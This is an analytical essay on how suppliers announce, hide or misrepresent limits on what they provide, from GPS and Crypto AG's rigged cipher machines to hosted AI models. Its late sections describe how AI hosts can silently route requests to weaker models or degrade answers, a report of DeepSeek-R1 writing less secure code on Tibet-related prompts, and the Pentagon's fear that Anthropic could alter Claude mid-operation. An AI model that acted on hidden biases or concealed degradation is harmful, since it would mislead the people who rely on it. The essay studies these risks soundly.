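Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His statement could be true even if Khan had lost his account, since Smith was talking about services to the institution. Hugh Milward, another Microsoft executive, went further, telling a committee of the British Parliament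 that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

Chavez notes that Microsoft corrected that testimony after reports that it had threatened to end the court's service. If those reports are right, the court may have taken the final step, but under a threat from Microsoft, which was responding to American law. Each party contributed to the outcome, so an account that names only one is misleading.

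Sanctions law could explain the disconnection, since Khan was sanctioned before he lost his email. But up to three months passed before the loss became public, so Microsoft seems to have had some choice about when and how to comply. When Washington sanctioned four ICC judges in June 2025, Microsoft told the *New York Times* that it had not suspended their accounts, so the law either required less than the company had first assumed or left it more room to protect the customer. The third test cannot yet settle the matter, because the sanctions were still in force when Khan moved to a Swiss email provider.

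Outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision Microsoft, the court and the American government each made without seeing the letters between them. Other governments had relied on Microsoft's version. When a member of the British Parliament asked what the case meant for the government's use of Microsoft products, ministers replied in July 2025 that the company had strongly denied the reports and that further comment would be inappropriate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). The court, which knew what Microsoft had told it, decided to replace the company's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, as Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reported.

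## Announced, private and concealed restrictions

Karim Khan plainly lost his email, and the argument was over who had cut it off. Suppliers can also hide the restriction itself. A supplier makes an announced restriction public, tells only the recipient about a private one, and keeps a concealed one from the recipient as well. Many real cases are mixed, because a supplier can reveal part of a restriction and hide the rest. Full disclosure would cover five things:

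- **existence**: that there is a limit at all
- **scope**: which functions, targets or quantities it covers
- **reason**: why the supplier imposed it
- **trigger**: what would start, tighten or end it
- **legal authority**: the law or contract that allows it.

The supplier can disclose a restriction to the recipient, the rival, its own legislature or the public, and it chooses when to do so. A buyer who learns of a range limit before signing can ask for a lower price or look for another supplier, but one who learns of it during a war has few options. When the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

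### Silence and false statements

A supplier that declines to answer leaves the recipient uncertain, while one that lies may lead the recipient to plan around a false belief. In December 2022 reporters asked the Pentagon whether it had altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers to prevent them from firing longer-range missiles. Its spokesman, Patrick Ryder, declined to answer, saying that the Pentagon did not comment publicly on how it configured systems for allies and partners, according to Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn't fire long-range missiles*. His reply would have been honest whether or not the launchers had been altered.

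Some statements are harder to classify. In June 2022 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the launchers and their rockets would let Ukraine reach any target inside its own territory that it needed to hit. The rockets could not reach Crimea from Ukrainian lines, so his statement was true only if Ukraine did not need to hit anything there. In October 2025 President Trump called a report about American limits on Ukrainian strikes "FAKE NEWS!" but, as Defense One's *The D Brief* (2025) pointed out, did not deny its central claim, so Ukraine could learn almost nothing from his response.

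Lying is riskier for the supplier than staying silent, because later evidence can prove the lie false. Until then, the lie is more useful to the supplier, because a convincing answer may keep the recipient from running the tests that silence might prompt.

### GPS and Galileo

Until May 2000, the United States openly reduced the accuracy of the free civilian signal that its Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast to users worldwide. It called this Selective Availability. During the 1990s, civilian readings could be off by as much as 100 metres, according to the official page *GPS Modernization*.

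Users knew that the limit existed, roughly how large it was, and that its purpose was national security. They could also correct much of the resulting error. A ground station at a known position can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers, and the US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships. Another official page, *Selective Availability*, explains that the degradation could not be confined to one region, so the government could not use it against an enemy without affecting every civilian user.

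In 1996 President Clinton committed the United States to stop degrading civilian GPS signals by 2006, and he ended the practice on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited the benefits to transport, science and business, and threat assessments that found ending it would have little effect on national security. He added that the armed forces had shown they could instead deny GPS signals in a particular region. The United States had therefore replaced one restriction with another, which it announced without saying exactly when it would use it. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected rival theories about his motives from internet messages, including that he wanted to undercut a planned European system or help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign.

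After the attacks of September 2001, the government repeated in a notice that it had no intention of using Selective Availability again, and reminded users that GPS was responsive to the National Command Authorities, meaning the president and the secretary of defence. In September 2007 President George W. Bush accepted a Defense Department recommendation to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian signal, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). This assurance was firmer than the earlier one because restoring a feature that the satellites lack takes years, whereas a president can drop a policy in a day. It became firm only gradually, as new satellites replaced the old ones.

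Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. In its proposal, *Galileo* (1999), the European Commission reported that American negotiators had refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. If Europe accepted GPS as the global standard, the Americans would consider stating their intent to end Selective Availability and to give notice before withdrawing the signal. The Commission preferred to spend an estimated €2.2–2.9 billion on separate satellites, and still did in late 2000, after Selective Availability had ended. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reported the objection that a GPS receiver guaranteed neither accuracy nor continuity of service. In 2001 France's president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo the EU would become an "industrial and economic vassal" of the United States, according to Aviation Today (2002).

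Selective Availability was only one of the Commission's reasons for wanting Galileo. The Commission also wanted a share of a market that it thought could reach €40 billion by 2005, and protection against any future American charges for the signal. It wanted Galileo to be able to deny service to enemy forces in wartime, so it did not object to restrictions in general. It wanted Europe to control that decision, and American openness could not provide that control. The European Space Agency still gives independence as the main reason for the project in *Why Europe needs Galileo*.

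### South Korea's missile limits

South Korea knew the limits on its missiles because it had negotiated them. In 1979 it agreed to limit them to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms in return for American missile technology, according to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021). South Korea had ended a nuclear weapons programme only a few years earlier, and the United States did not want it to have missiles that could deliver a nuclear warhead.

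The two governments loosened the limits in stages. The first four steps below follow the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020).

| Year | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Range limit rises to 300 km | South Korea joins the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that limits missile exports |
| 2012 | Range limit rises to 800 km | North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship and shelled an island in 2010 |
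| 2017 | Payload limit ends | North Korea's missiles are improving fast |
| 2020 | South Korea may use solid fuel in space rockets without limits | It wants to launch its own surveillance satellites |
| 2021 | All limits end | The two presidents meet in Washington |

Defense News dates the first step to 1997. *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) reports that the numerical limits on South Korea's missiles were public, but the agreement was still classified when it ended. China and North Korea could therefore read the limits but not the definitions and exceptions behind them.

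The published range limit could also mislead. A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a range limit means little without a payload limit. South Korea's Hyunmoo-4, first tested in 2020, reportedly carries about 2,000 kilograms over 800 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that it would fly more than 1,000 kilometres with half that load. After 2017, South Korea could therefore comply with the published limit and still have a missile that could exceed it. The Carnegie Endowment urged Seoul to reassure its neighbours by publishing its plans for satellite launches and large solid-fuel rockets.

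The United States was reliable here, since it changed the terms by agreement and always in the direction South Korea wanted. But a recipient can still resent a restriction that it knows about and has signed. South Korean officials kept pressing for longer ranges, and when the limits ended after 42 years, Chung Sye-kyun, who had stepped down as prime minister the month before, celebrated "missile sovereignty".

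### The review of Ukrainian strikes

In 2025 the United States restricted Ukraine's strikes on Russia without announcing it. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the restriction on 23 August, and The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles* (2025) summarised its report. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, had designed a review that gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the final say over such strikes. Since late spring Ukraine had not fired any of its American ATACMS missiles into Russia. The review also covered British Storm Shadow missiles, because they relied on American targeting data.

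Two American officials said that Ukraine had asked to strike at least one target with ATACMS and been refused. Ukraine must have known about the restriction by then at the latest, so in that respect it was private. It is unclear whether Ukraine knew the criteria or what would end the review.

In public, however, Trump said on 21 August that Ukraine had no chance of winning if it could not attack Russia, and he criticised Biden for holding it back. Officials then told the *Journal* that his words did not signal a change of policy. Trump had earlier taken the opposite position, saying that he strongly disagreed with Biden's decision to allow such strikes. At first, the only evidence for the review came from anonymous officials. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House, the Pentagon and the Ukrainian government did not immediately comment, according to Arab News'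 *Pentagon restricts Ukraine's use of US missiles against Russia, WSJ reports* (2025).

The United States eased the restriction just as quietly. In October it moved authority over strikes from Hegseth to General Alexus Grynkewich, its top commander in Europe. It had approved no strikes until then, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that To Vima republished as *U.S. Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Western Long-Range Missiles*. On 21 October Ukraine hit an explosives plant in Bryansk with a Storm Shadow. A NATO spokesman, Colonel Martin O'Donnell, said that Ukraine did not need the alliance's permission to strike deep inside Russia. This was true of drones Ukraine made itself, but Ukraine needs American consent to fire missiles that rely on American targeting data.

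### HIMARS and a secret delivery

It is uncertain whether even Ukraine knew that the United States had modified the HIMARS launchers it sent. Some of the restriction was public from the start. On 30 May 2022 President Biden said the United States would not send Ukraine rocket systems that could strike into Russia, and President Zelensky promised not to use the launchers to do so, according to The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine*. The United States then sent only the 80-kilometre rockets and withheld the longer-range ATACMS missiles.

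The lock on the launchers themselves became public only in December 2022, when American officials described it to the *Wall Street Journal*. They said it was there partly out of fear that Ukraine might stop keeping its promise. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* gave a reduced version of the launcher's software as one likely explanation of how the lock worked. A physical barrier would be difficult because the missiles come in sealed canisters with the same outer dimensions as those of the shorter-range rockets.

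Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw no point in such a lock because Ukraine had no ATACMS to fire. But eight other countries owned the missiles, including Poland, Romania and Turkey, and one of them might have given Ukraine some without the required American permission. The lock therefore guarded against an ally breaking the rules as well as against Ukraine. Cancian suspected a different restriction, which nobody has confirmed, in which the devices that load target coordinates into rockets and shells had a no-fire zone covering Russia.

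It is unclear from the reports whether Washington told Kyiv about the alteration. An anonymous Ukrainian military official doubted on technical grounds that the alteration was possible. He may not have known about it or may not have wanted to admit it, or the *Journal*'s sources may have been wrong. Ukraine first fired ATACMS in October 2023, so either the United States had removed the lock from at least some launchers by then or Ukraine used launchers from another country.

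In April 2024 it emerged that the United States had secretly sent Ukraine longer-range missiles. Biden had approved the 300-kilometre version of ATACMS in February, and the United States included a significant number in an aid package the next month without announcing it. While the delivery was still secret, members of Congress were demanding that the government send these missiles. Ukraine used them against an airfield in Crimea in mid-April, and American officials confirmed the delivery about a week later, according to ABC News' *Ukraine uses long-range missiles secretly provided by US to hit Russian-held areas*.

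Washington hid the delivery of the missiles but announced the limit on their use. A State Department spokesman said that Biden had told his staff to specify that Ukraine use them only within its own territory. Ukraine shared the secret and had a say in when it ended, because Washington waited for Kyiv's approval before confirming the delivery. One American official said the administration had warned Moscow in 2023 that if Russia obtained long-range ballistic missiles and used them in Ukraine, Washington would supply Ukraine with the same kind. For a time, Russia therefore knew more than most American legislators about what might end the restriction on supplying them. Russia then used North Korean missiles.

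### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG concealed both the restriction on its products and who owned the company. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, which used them for diplomatic and military messages. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. Greg Miller of the *Washington Post* reported this in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), drawing on a classified CIA history that the newspaper obtained with the German broadcaster ZDF.

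The arrangement grew out of the ordinary practice of selling downgraded versions for export. In the 1950s the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with American codebreakers to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. Everyone else got older and weaker models. When electronics replaced mechanical parts in the 1960s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began designing the machines' inner workings. A good cipher machine mixes each message with a stream of characters that looks random and takes extremely long to repeat. In the rigged machines, the stream repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Some friendly governments received secure versions that looked the same as the rigged ones.

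Customers did notice problems. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at the company, travelled to Damascus to deal with complaints about the machines and apparently repaired their weaknesses without permission. The company dismissed him in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages.

Crypto AG also lied when customers became suspicious. After the Falklands war of 1982, Argentina suspected that its enemies had been reading its messages. The company sent its mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the Americans had probably broken an old device for scrambling speech, but that the main machine they used was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from the company. Widman's story worked partly because it admitted a smaller fault that explained the evidence Argentina already had.

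Most of the staff did not know about the scheme. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He could not have confessed to the scheme, because nobody had told him about it. A buyer who trusted the company because its salesmen seemed sincere would have been wrong.

### Why suppliers hide limits and why they announce them

A supplier may hide a limit from the recipient's rival, since a rival that knows a weapon's range can move its depots out of reach. It may also hope to avoid criticism at home. Nine days after the Pentagon's strike review became public, the Wall Street Journal opinion article *By Tying Ukraine's Hands, the Pentagon Undermines Trump* (2025) accused officials of quietly reviving a Biden-era policy. A supplier may also want to keep the limit from its other customers. When the War Zone reported the HIMARS alteration, it immediately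 asked what else the United States might have changed, and any foreign owner of an American launcher could ask the same about its own.

Secrecy can also keep a limit effective. Ukraine replaced the electronics missing from its American howitzers because it could see they were missing. Crypto AG's weakened encryption had to stay secret, because customers would have thrown the machines away if they had known about it. By contrast, the cap on South Korean missiles could work only if South Korea knew about it.

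The main reasons to announce a limit are to reassure a rival and to deter misuse. As the model of preventive war implies, a restriction stops a rival from attacking early only if the rival sees and believes it. Biden's statement of May 2022 was presumably meant for Moscow as much as for Americans. It is odd, then, that his administration did not announce the lock on the launchers. A physical lock is stronger evidence of restraint than a promise, and officials described it as a precaution against a wider war. The administration may have told Russia privately, though there is no public evidence that it did. Or the leak may have served as the announcement, since officials speaking anonymously to a newspaper can get a message to Moscow without insulting Kyiv in public or explaining the technical details.

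Suppliers therefore often have to choose which audience to prioritize. Disclosing the limit on a launcher's range would have reassured Russia about its own territory, but Russia would also have learned where to keep its depots in occupied Ukraine, and Ukraine would have learned that its main supplier did not trust its word.

### What buyers can infer from silence

Economists argue that secrecy of this kind should collapse by itself. The argument goes back to two 1981 articles, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose that an exported weapon keeps between 0 and 100 per cent of its full function, with every level equally likely. The supplier knows the level and can prove it at no cost, or stay silent, but it can't lie. The buyer pays in proportion to the function it expects.

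If every supplier stayed silent, the buyer would expect 50. Any supplier whose weapon keeps more than 50 would then do better to prove it. Once those suppliers have done so, only the lower half is still silent, and the buyer expects 25 from a silent supplier. Suppliers between 25 and 50 now want to prove their level, which lowers the buyer's expectation to 12.5, and so on. Eventually every supplier discloses except the very worst, and the buyer treats silence as a sign of the most severe restriction possible. Economists call this unravelling.

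The result depends on strong assumptions and changes a good deal when one of them fails. If proof costs the supplier an amount k, a supplier discloses only when its level is above 2k, the point at which its level minus k equals the average level of the silent suppliers. If only half of suppliers have any proof to show, and the buyer can't tell which half, a silent supplier may simply have none.

| Assumption | Suppliers that stay silent | What the buyer expects from a silent supplier |
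|---|---|---|
| Proof is free and every supplier has it | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| Proof costs 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| Proof costs 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| Proof is free but half of suppliers have none | Those without proof, and any others below about 41 | About 41 |
| No supplier has proof | All | 50 |

The main drawback of proving that a weapon is unaltered is that the proof would reveal secrets. To show that a launcher was unaltered, the Pentagon might have had to open its software to inspection. It would also have had to break its rule of never discussing configurations. If it answered whenever the answer was welcome, its next refusal to comment would suggest that the answer was unwelcome. Because it refuses every time, buyers can't learn much from any one refusal.

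Crypto AG is an example of the last row. Suppliers of secure and rigged machines would both call them unbreakable, so the claim is informative only if the buyer can test it or the supplier would suffer for lying. Few governments had the mathematicians to test a cipher properly. According to Miller, the Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected its ties to the West. They acted much as the unravelling argument implies buyers should, but they could do without the company because they had experts who could build their own machines. Checking is even harder with online services, because the supplier keeps the machine and the user has no hardware to open to look for silent degradation.

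The argument also assumes that a silent supplier is hiding something from the buyer, but in 2024 the US government was hiding its delivery of ATACMS missiles from everyone else. Members of Congress wrongly took its silence to mean that it had not sent them. When a supplier has both an ally and a rival to consider, its silence has no single worst meaning, because it may be concealing a lock that would disappoint the ally or a delivery that would alarm the rival.

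Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin gave one player a secret number to reveal truthfully or withhold. A second player then guessed the number. When the first player withheld it, the second player guessed too high, so players with low numbers gained by keeping quiet. Guesses improved when players received feedback after each round. A state that buys a fighter once in thirty years has few chances to learn from such feedback.

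Before signing, a buyer can ask the supplier a specific question, such as whether the launcher differs from the supplier's own in any way that affects which missiles it can fire. A refusal to answer is more informative than general silence about restrictions, as long as the supplier answers such questions for other buyers.

### What discovery costs the supplier

A recipient that discovers a hidden limit has to reconsider everything else the supplier has sold it. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its supplier is a habitual concealer, which puts hidden limits in half of its products, while other suppliers put them in only 2 per cent. Before any discovery, the chance that a given product has a hidden limit is about 7 per cent. After one discovery, the chance that the supplier is a habitual concealer rises to about 74 per cent, and the chance that the next product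 has a hidden limit rises to about 37 per cent. The supplier's products without hidden limits then lose value too, and the supplier may find this hard to repair because the recipient no longer believes its assurances.

Whether the recipient acts on its suspicion depends on its alternatives. Ukraine kept accepting American weapons after both leaks, and no other country could have replaced them at the time. Crypto AG lost customers after Bühler returned home and spoke publicly about his suspicions. Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia cancelled or suspended contracts, according to Miller. Iran, which had jailed Bühler, soon resumed its purchases.

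The full story came out in 2020, two years after the CIA had sold Crypto AG's assets. By then the agency had been reading other governments' messages for almost half a century, and exposure came too late to undo what it had learned. Much of the remaining harm fell on people who had gained nothing from the scheme, such as employees of the firm that had bought the company's name and international business. Switzerland also had to explain how a neutral country had come to host the operation. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss intelligence service had known about the rigged machines since 1993.

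The harm a supplier does itself by concealing a restriction is the difference between what happens when buyers discover it and what would have happened if the supplier had been open. Crypto AG's customers would never have knowingly bought rigged machines, so exposure lost the company only business it had won through secrecy. Ukraine would almost certainly have accepted the HIMARS launchers with the lock announced, since it already knew that Washington was refusing to send ATACMS. If the United States did hide the lock from Kyiv, it risked some of Ukraine's trust for very little gain. Announcing a restriction can also lead users to build an alternative. The United States announced Selective Availability on GPS and later stopped using it, but Europe still paid for its own navigation satellites.

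## What changes when the capability is a hosted service

Crypto AG had to hand customers its rigged machines, and its engineer in Damascus was apparently able to repair them. A customer who uses a model over a network has no machine to repair, and the supplier can decide what the customer gets with each request. How much power this gives the supplier depends on who holds the model weights and who holds the chips.

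### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | How fast | For whom | What suppliers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient holds weights and chips | Nobody from a distance, unless the equipment has a hidden lock; chip makers and governments can refuse new chips and updates | Months or years | One buyer or a whole country | Usually nothing about its use |
| Recipient holds chips, developer hosts the model | The developer, its cloud provider, or a government with power over either | Minutes for the model; the chips keep running | One account, a country or everyone | Requests and answers, but no other work on the chips |
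| Recipient holds weights, rents chips | The cloud provider, or a government with power over it | Minutes, unless the contract requires notice | One customer, a country or everyone | Identity, payments and amount of use; also the content, unless the customer protects it |
| Everything hosted | The developer, the cloud provider, or a government with power over either | Minutes | One request, one account, a country or everyone | Identity, requests, answers and patterns of use |

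If a defence ministry translates intercepted messages by running an open-weight model on its own chips, the developer never sees the messages, and a refusal to supply newer models or chips would hurt the ministry only gradually. But the weights may contain a flaw or limit the ministry doesn't know about. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote insecure code in 19 per cent of its tests, but in 27 per cent when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training and not deliberate sabotage.

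The ministry might instead send its messages to a better model on the developer's machines and keep its own chips for other work. The developer can end this access at once, but the ministry can then load an open-weight model onto its chips and carry on with weaker translations. If the hosted model is worth 100 a year and the open one 70, the ministry loses 30 a year once it has switched. Without its own chips, it loses all 100 until it finds some to rent, and in a crisis many others may be trying to rent them too.

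If the ministry rents chips and loads its own weights onto them, the developer has no say. The cloud provider can close the account, but the ministry can take its copy of the weights to another provider that has room. The ministry can also keep the provider from reading the messages by using confidential computing, in which a chip works on data in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. Chavez says this increasingly works for running a finished model but is not yet a complete solution for large-scale training.

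When everything is hosted, the ministry needs no data centre and gets the best model on offer, but more parties can cut off its access. The developer and the cloud provider may be different companies under different governments. Some hosted services are harder to cut off. Google, for example, offers a cloud that has no connection to outside networks, so nobody can switch it off over the internet, though its users still depend on Google for new versions.

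### The controls a host has

A host must know who its customers are to treat them differently. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its models in their own software. Developers are stricter with models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly technology companies and others responsible for important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

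Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. The publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI announced this arrangement, so ordinary customers know that others have a more capable version, but they can't see exactly how much the two versions differ.

A host can estimate a customer's location from its network address, but the customer can disguise its location by sending its traffic through another country. Hosts can also restrict access by ownership, which is harder to disguise. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by businesses based in unsupported regions, such as China, wherever the company operates. A host can also limit how much each customer uses the service. A low enough limit would leave an army with enough use for a few analysts but not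 for the whole force, even if each answer were as good as before.

A developer can restrict the use of its model at several levels. Judge Rita Lin described three for the public version of Claude in a March 2026 order, posted online as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity as it happens, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. It can change the safeguards quickly, but retraining the model takes longer. The policy depends on customers obeying it or fearing they will lose access.

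The same order describes Claude Gov, models for national security agencies. They have different safeguards, can analyse top-secret documents, and come with a policy that drops some civilian restrictions. A host can therefore sell different versions under nearly the same name, as the Soviet Union may have done with the T-72 tank. But the host can also replace a customer's version after the sale.

Finally, a host can send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose. In September 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT was moving individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model, and would tell users who asked which model was active. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and explained in the documentation that it might send requests with signs of cyber misuse to an older model. Unless the service also marks each affected answer, a user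 who has read the documentation still doesn't know which answers came from the weaker model.

### Narrow limits and silent degradation

A supplier that wants a launcher to fire at Crimea but not at Russia has to build that rule into the equipment or trust the recipient to follow it. A company that hosts an AI model can check every request and change the rules by the next day. It can block one army unit and keep serving the same country's hospitals. Governments don't always use this precision. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models covered every foreign national.

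The same controls let a host easily degrade the service without telling the customer. It can send some requests to a smaller model, give the model less computing time for each answer, or serve other customers first. None of this requires a separate product, and most of these steps save the host money. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of a customer's tasks, and the host secretly sends one request in five to a model that completes 60 per cent. The customer's success rate falls to 76 per cent, a drop that a customer whose tasks vary from week to week would have trouble noticing.

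The quality of a hosted service can drop for weeks before users learn why. In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes, and the company admitted that its own tests had missed the problem. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but users had no direct way to check this.

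Developers sometimes want to make answers worse for particular users. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make the answers less useful for such training without affecting legitimate customers. The policy is public, but a customer wrongly suspected by Anthropic might get worse answers and never learn why.

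There is no well-documented case of a developer secretly degrading a model for an allied government. Any of the employees who set up such a limit could reveal it, and the customer might detect it by comparing the model's answers with those from another account. But a developer that thought discovery unlikely could impose a limit for a week during a crisis and then remove it, leaving the customer without the physical evidence that a downgraded tank provides.

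### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX began providing internet service to Ukraine through its Starlink satellites within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukraine's army soon relied on it for communications and for controlling drones. SpaceX decides where Starlink terminals can connect, so a private company controlled where the army could use its main network.

In September 2022 Ukrainian drone boats carrying explosives lost their Starlink connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American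 sanctions on Crimea prevented him from providing service there without government approval.

Isaacson corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had refused to extend it. In this version, SpaceX refused to provide a new service rather than cutting off an existing one, but the boats stopped either way. And if the Ukrainians planned an attack without knowing where coverage ended, SpaceX had not made an important limit clear to them.

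A second dispute is over whether Musk cut off service that was already working. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that in late September 2022 he had ordered coverage cut in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine's army was advancing. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service. Ukrainian sources told Reuters that drones lost contact, artillery units had trouble aiming, and troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is right, Musk had already cut service in Ukraine when he wrote in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals there, however much he disagreed with Ukrainian policy.

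SpaceX has also limited particular uses of Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using the service to control drones, and that it had never intended the service as a weapon.

Russian forces obtained terminals too, and by early 2026 they were fitting them to attack drones. That February, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began blocking every terminal in Ukraine that was not registered with the Ukrainian authorities. Russian units lost their connections, and reportedly so did some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time. Unlike a geographic limit on coverage, the registration requirement could cut off one army while still serving another in the same area. It also gave Ukraine some of the control over access, because Ukraine decided which terminals to approve.

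### The pause in American intelligence, March 2025

Two days after President Trump halted arms deliveries to Ukraine in March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, confirmed the pause on 5 March and said Trump had doubts about President Zelensky's commitment to peace. On 7 March Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to a programme that provided commercial satellite images.

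Ukraine could not stockpile intelligence as it could shells, because old images of an airfield are little use once the aircraft have moved. It had other sources, including France, whose defence minister said it was still sharing intelligence. The US government controlled the suspended image programme, and Maxar said its other customers made their own decisions about what to share. So a friendly state with its own contract could still buy images and pass them on, if the contract allowed it.

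Accounts differ on whether the United States withheld only intelligence for strikes inside Russia or much more. The pause's effect on the fighting is also uncertain. Russian forces recaptured Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, at about the time the pause ended. But they had already been advancing there, and the effects of a pause of about a week are hard to separate from those of other events.

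The stated reason is easier to assess. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to immediately resume intelligence sharing and arms deliveries. The restriction ended when Ukraine did what Washington wanted, as one would expect if the stated reason was genuine.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those services for a unit of the ministry but continued to provide others,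 such as cybersecurity.

Smith said that Microsoft had examined only its own business records, not the customer's data. The company could see how much storage the ministry used, and where, but it did not know what the files contained. A review in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people, but Microsoft admitted at the time that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. The suspected breach came to light only because journalists had sources inside the unit. A use condition on hosted storage may therefore be nearly as hard to enforce as one on a missile if the host respects its customer's privacy.

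The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the August article, weeks before the company acted. An Israeli official said losing the services did not damage the military's capabilities. A customer can apparently lose a hosted service with little harm if it has warning, keeps its data in a form it can move, and has another provider willing to take it.

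### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American military itself feared being cut off by a supplier. It had used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir, a defence software company, since November 2024, and Claude Gov since March 2025. When the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed a new contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed except for two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for which it thought Claude unsafe. Its existing policy ruled out both.

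On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop these exceptions, according to Lin's injunction ruling. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. The company sued in two courts.

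The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if it thought the military was crossing the company's limits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a declaration to the court that the company could not do this. He said it had no back door or remote kill switch, its staff could not log in to the military's systems, and updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

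In August Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she found that the Pentagon's assessment was based on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected, and that the designation punished the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation under another law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The judges relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into the model, and said the company's motives did not matter.

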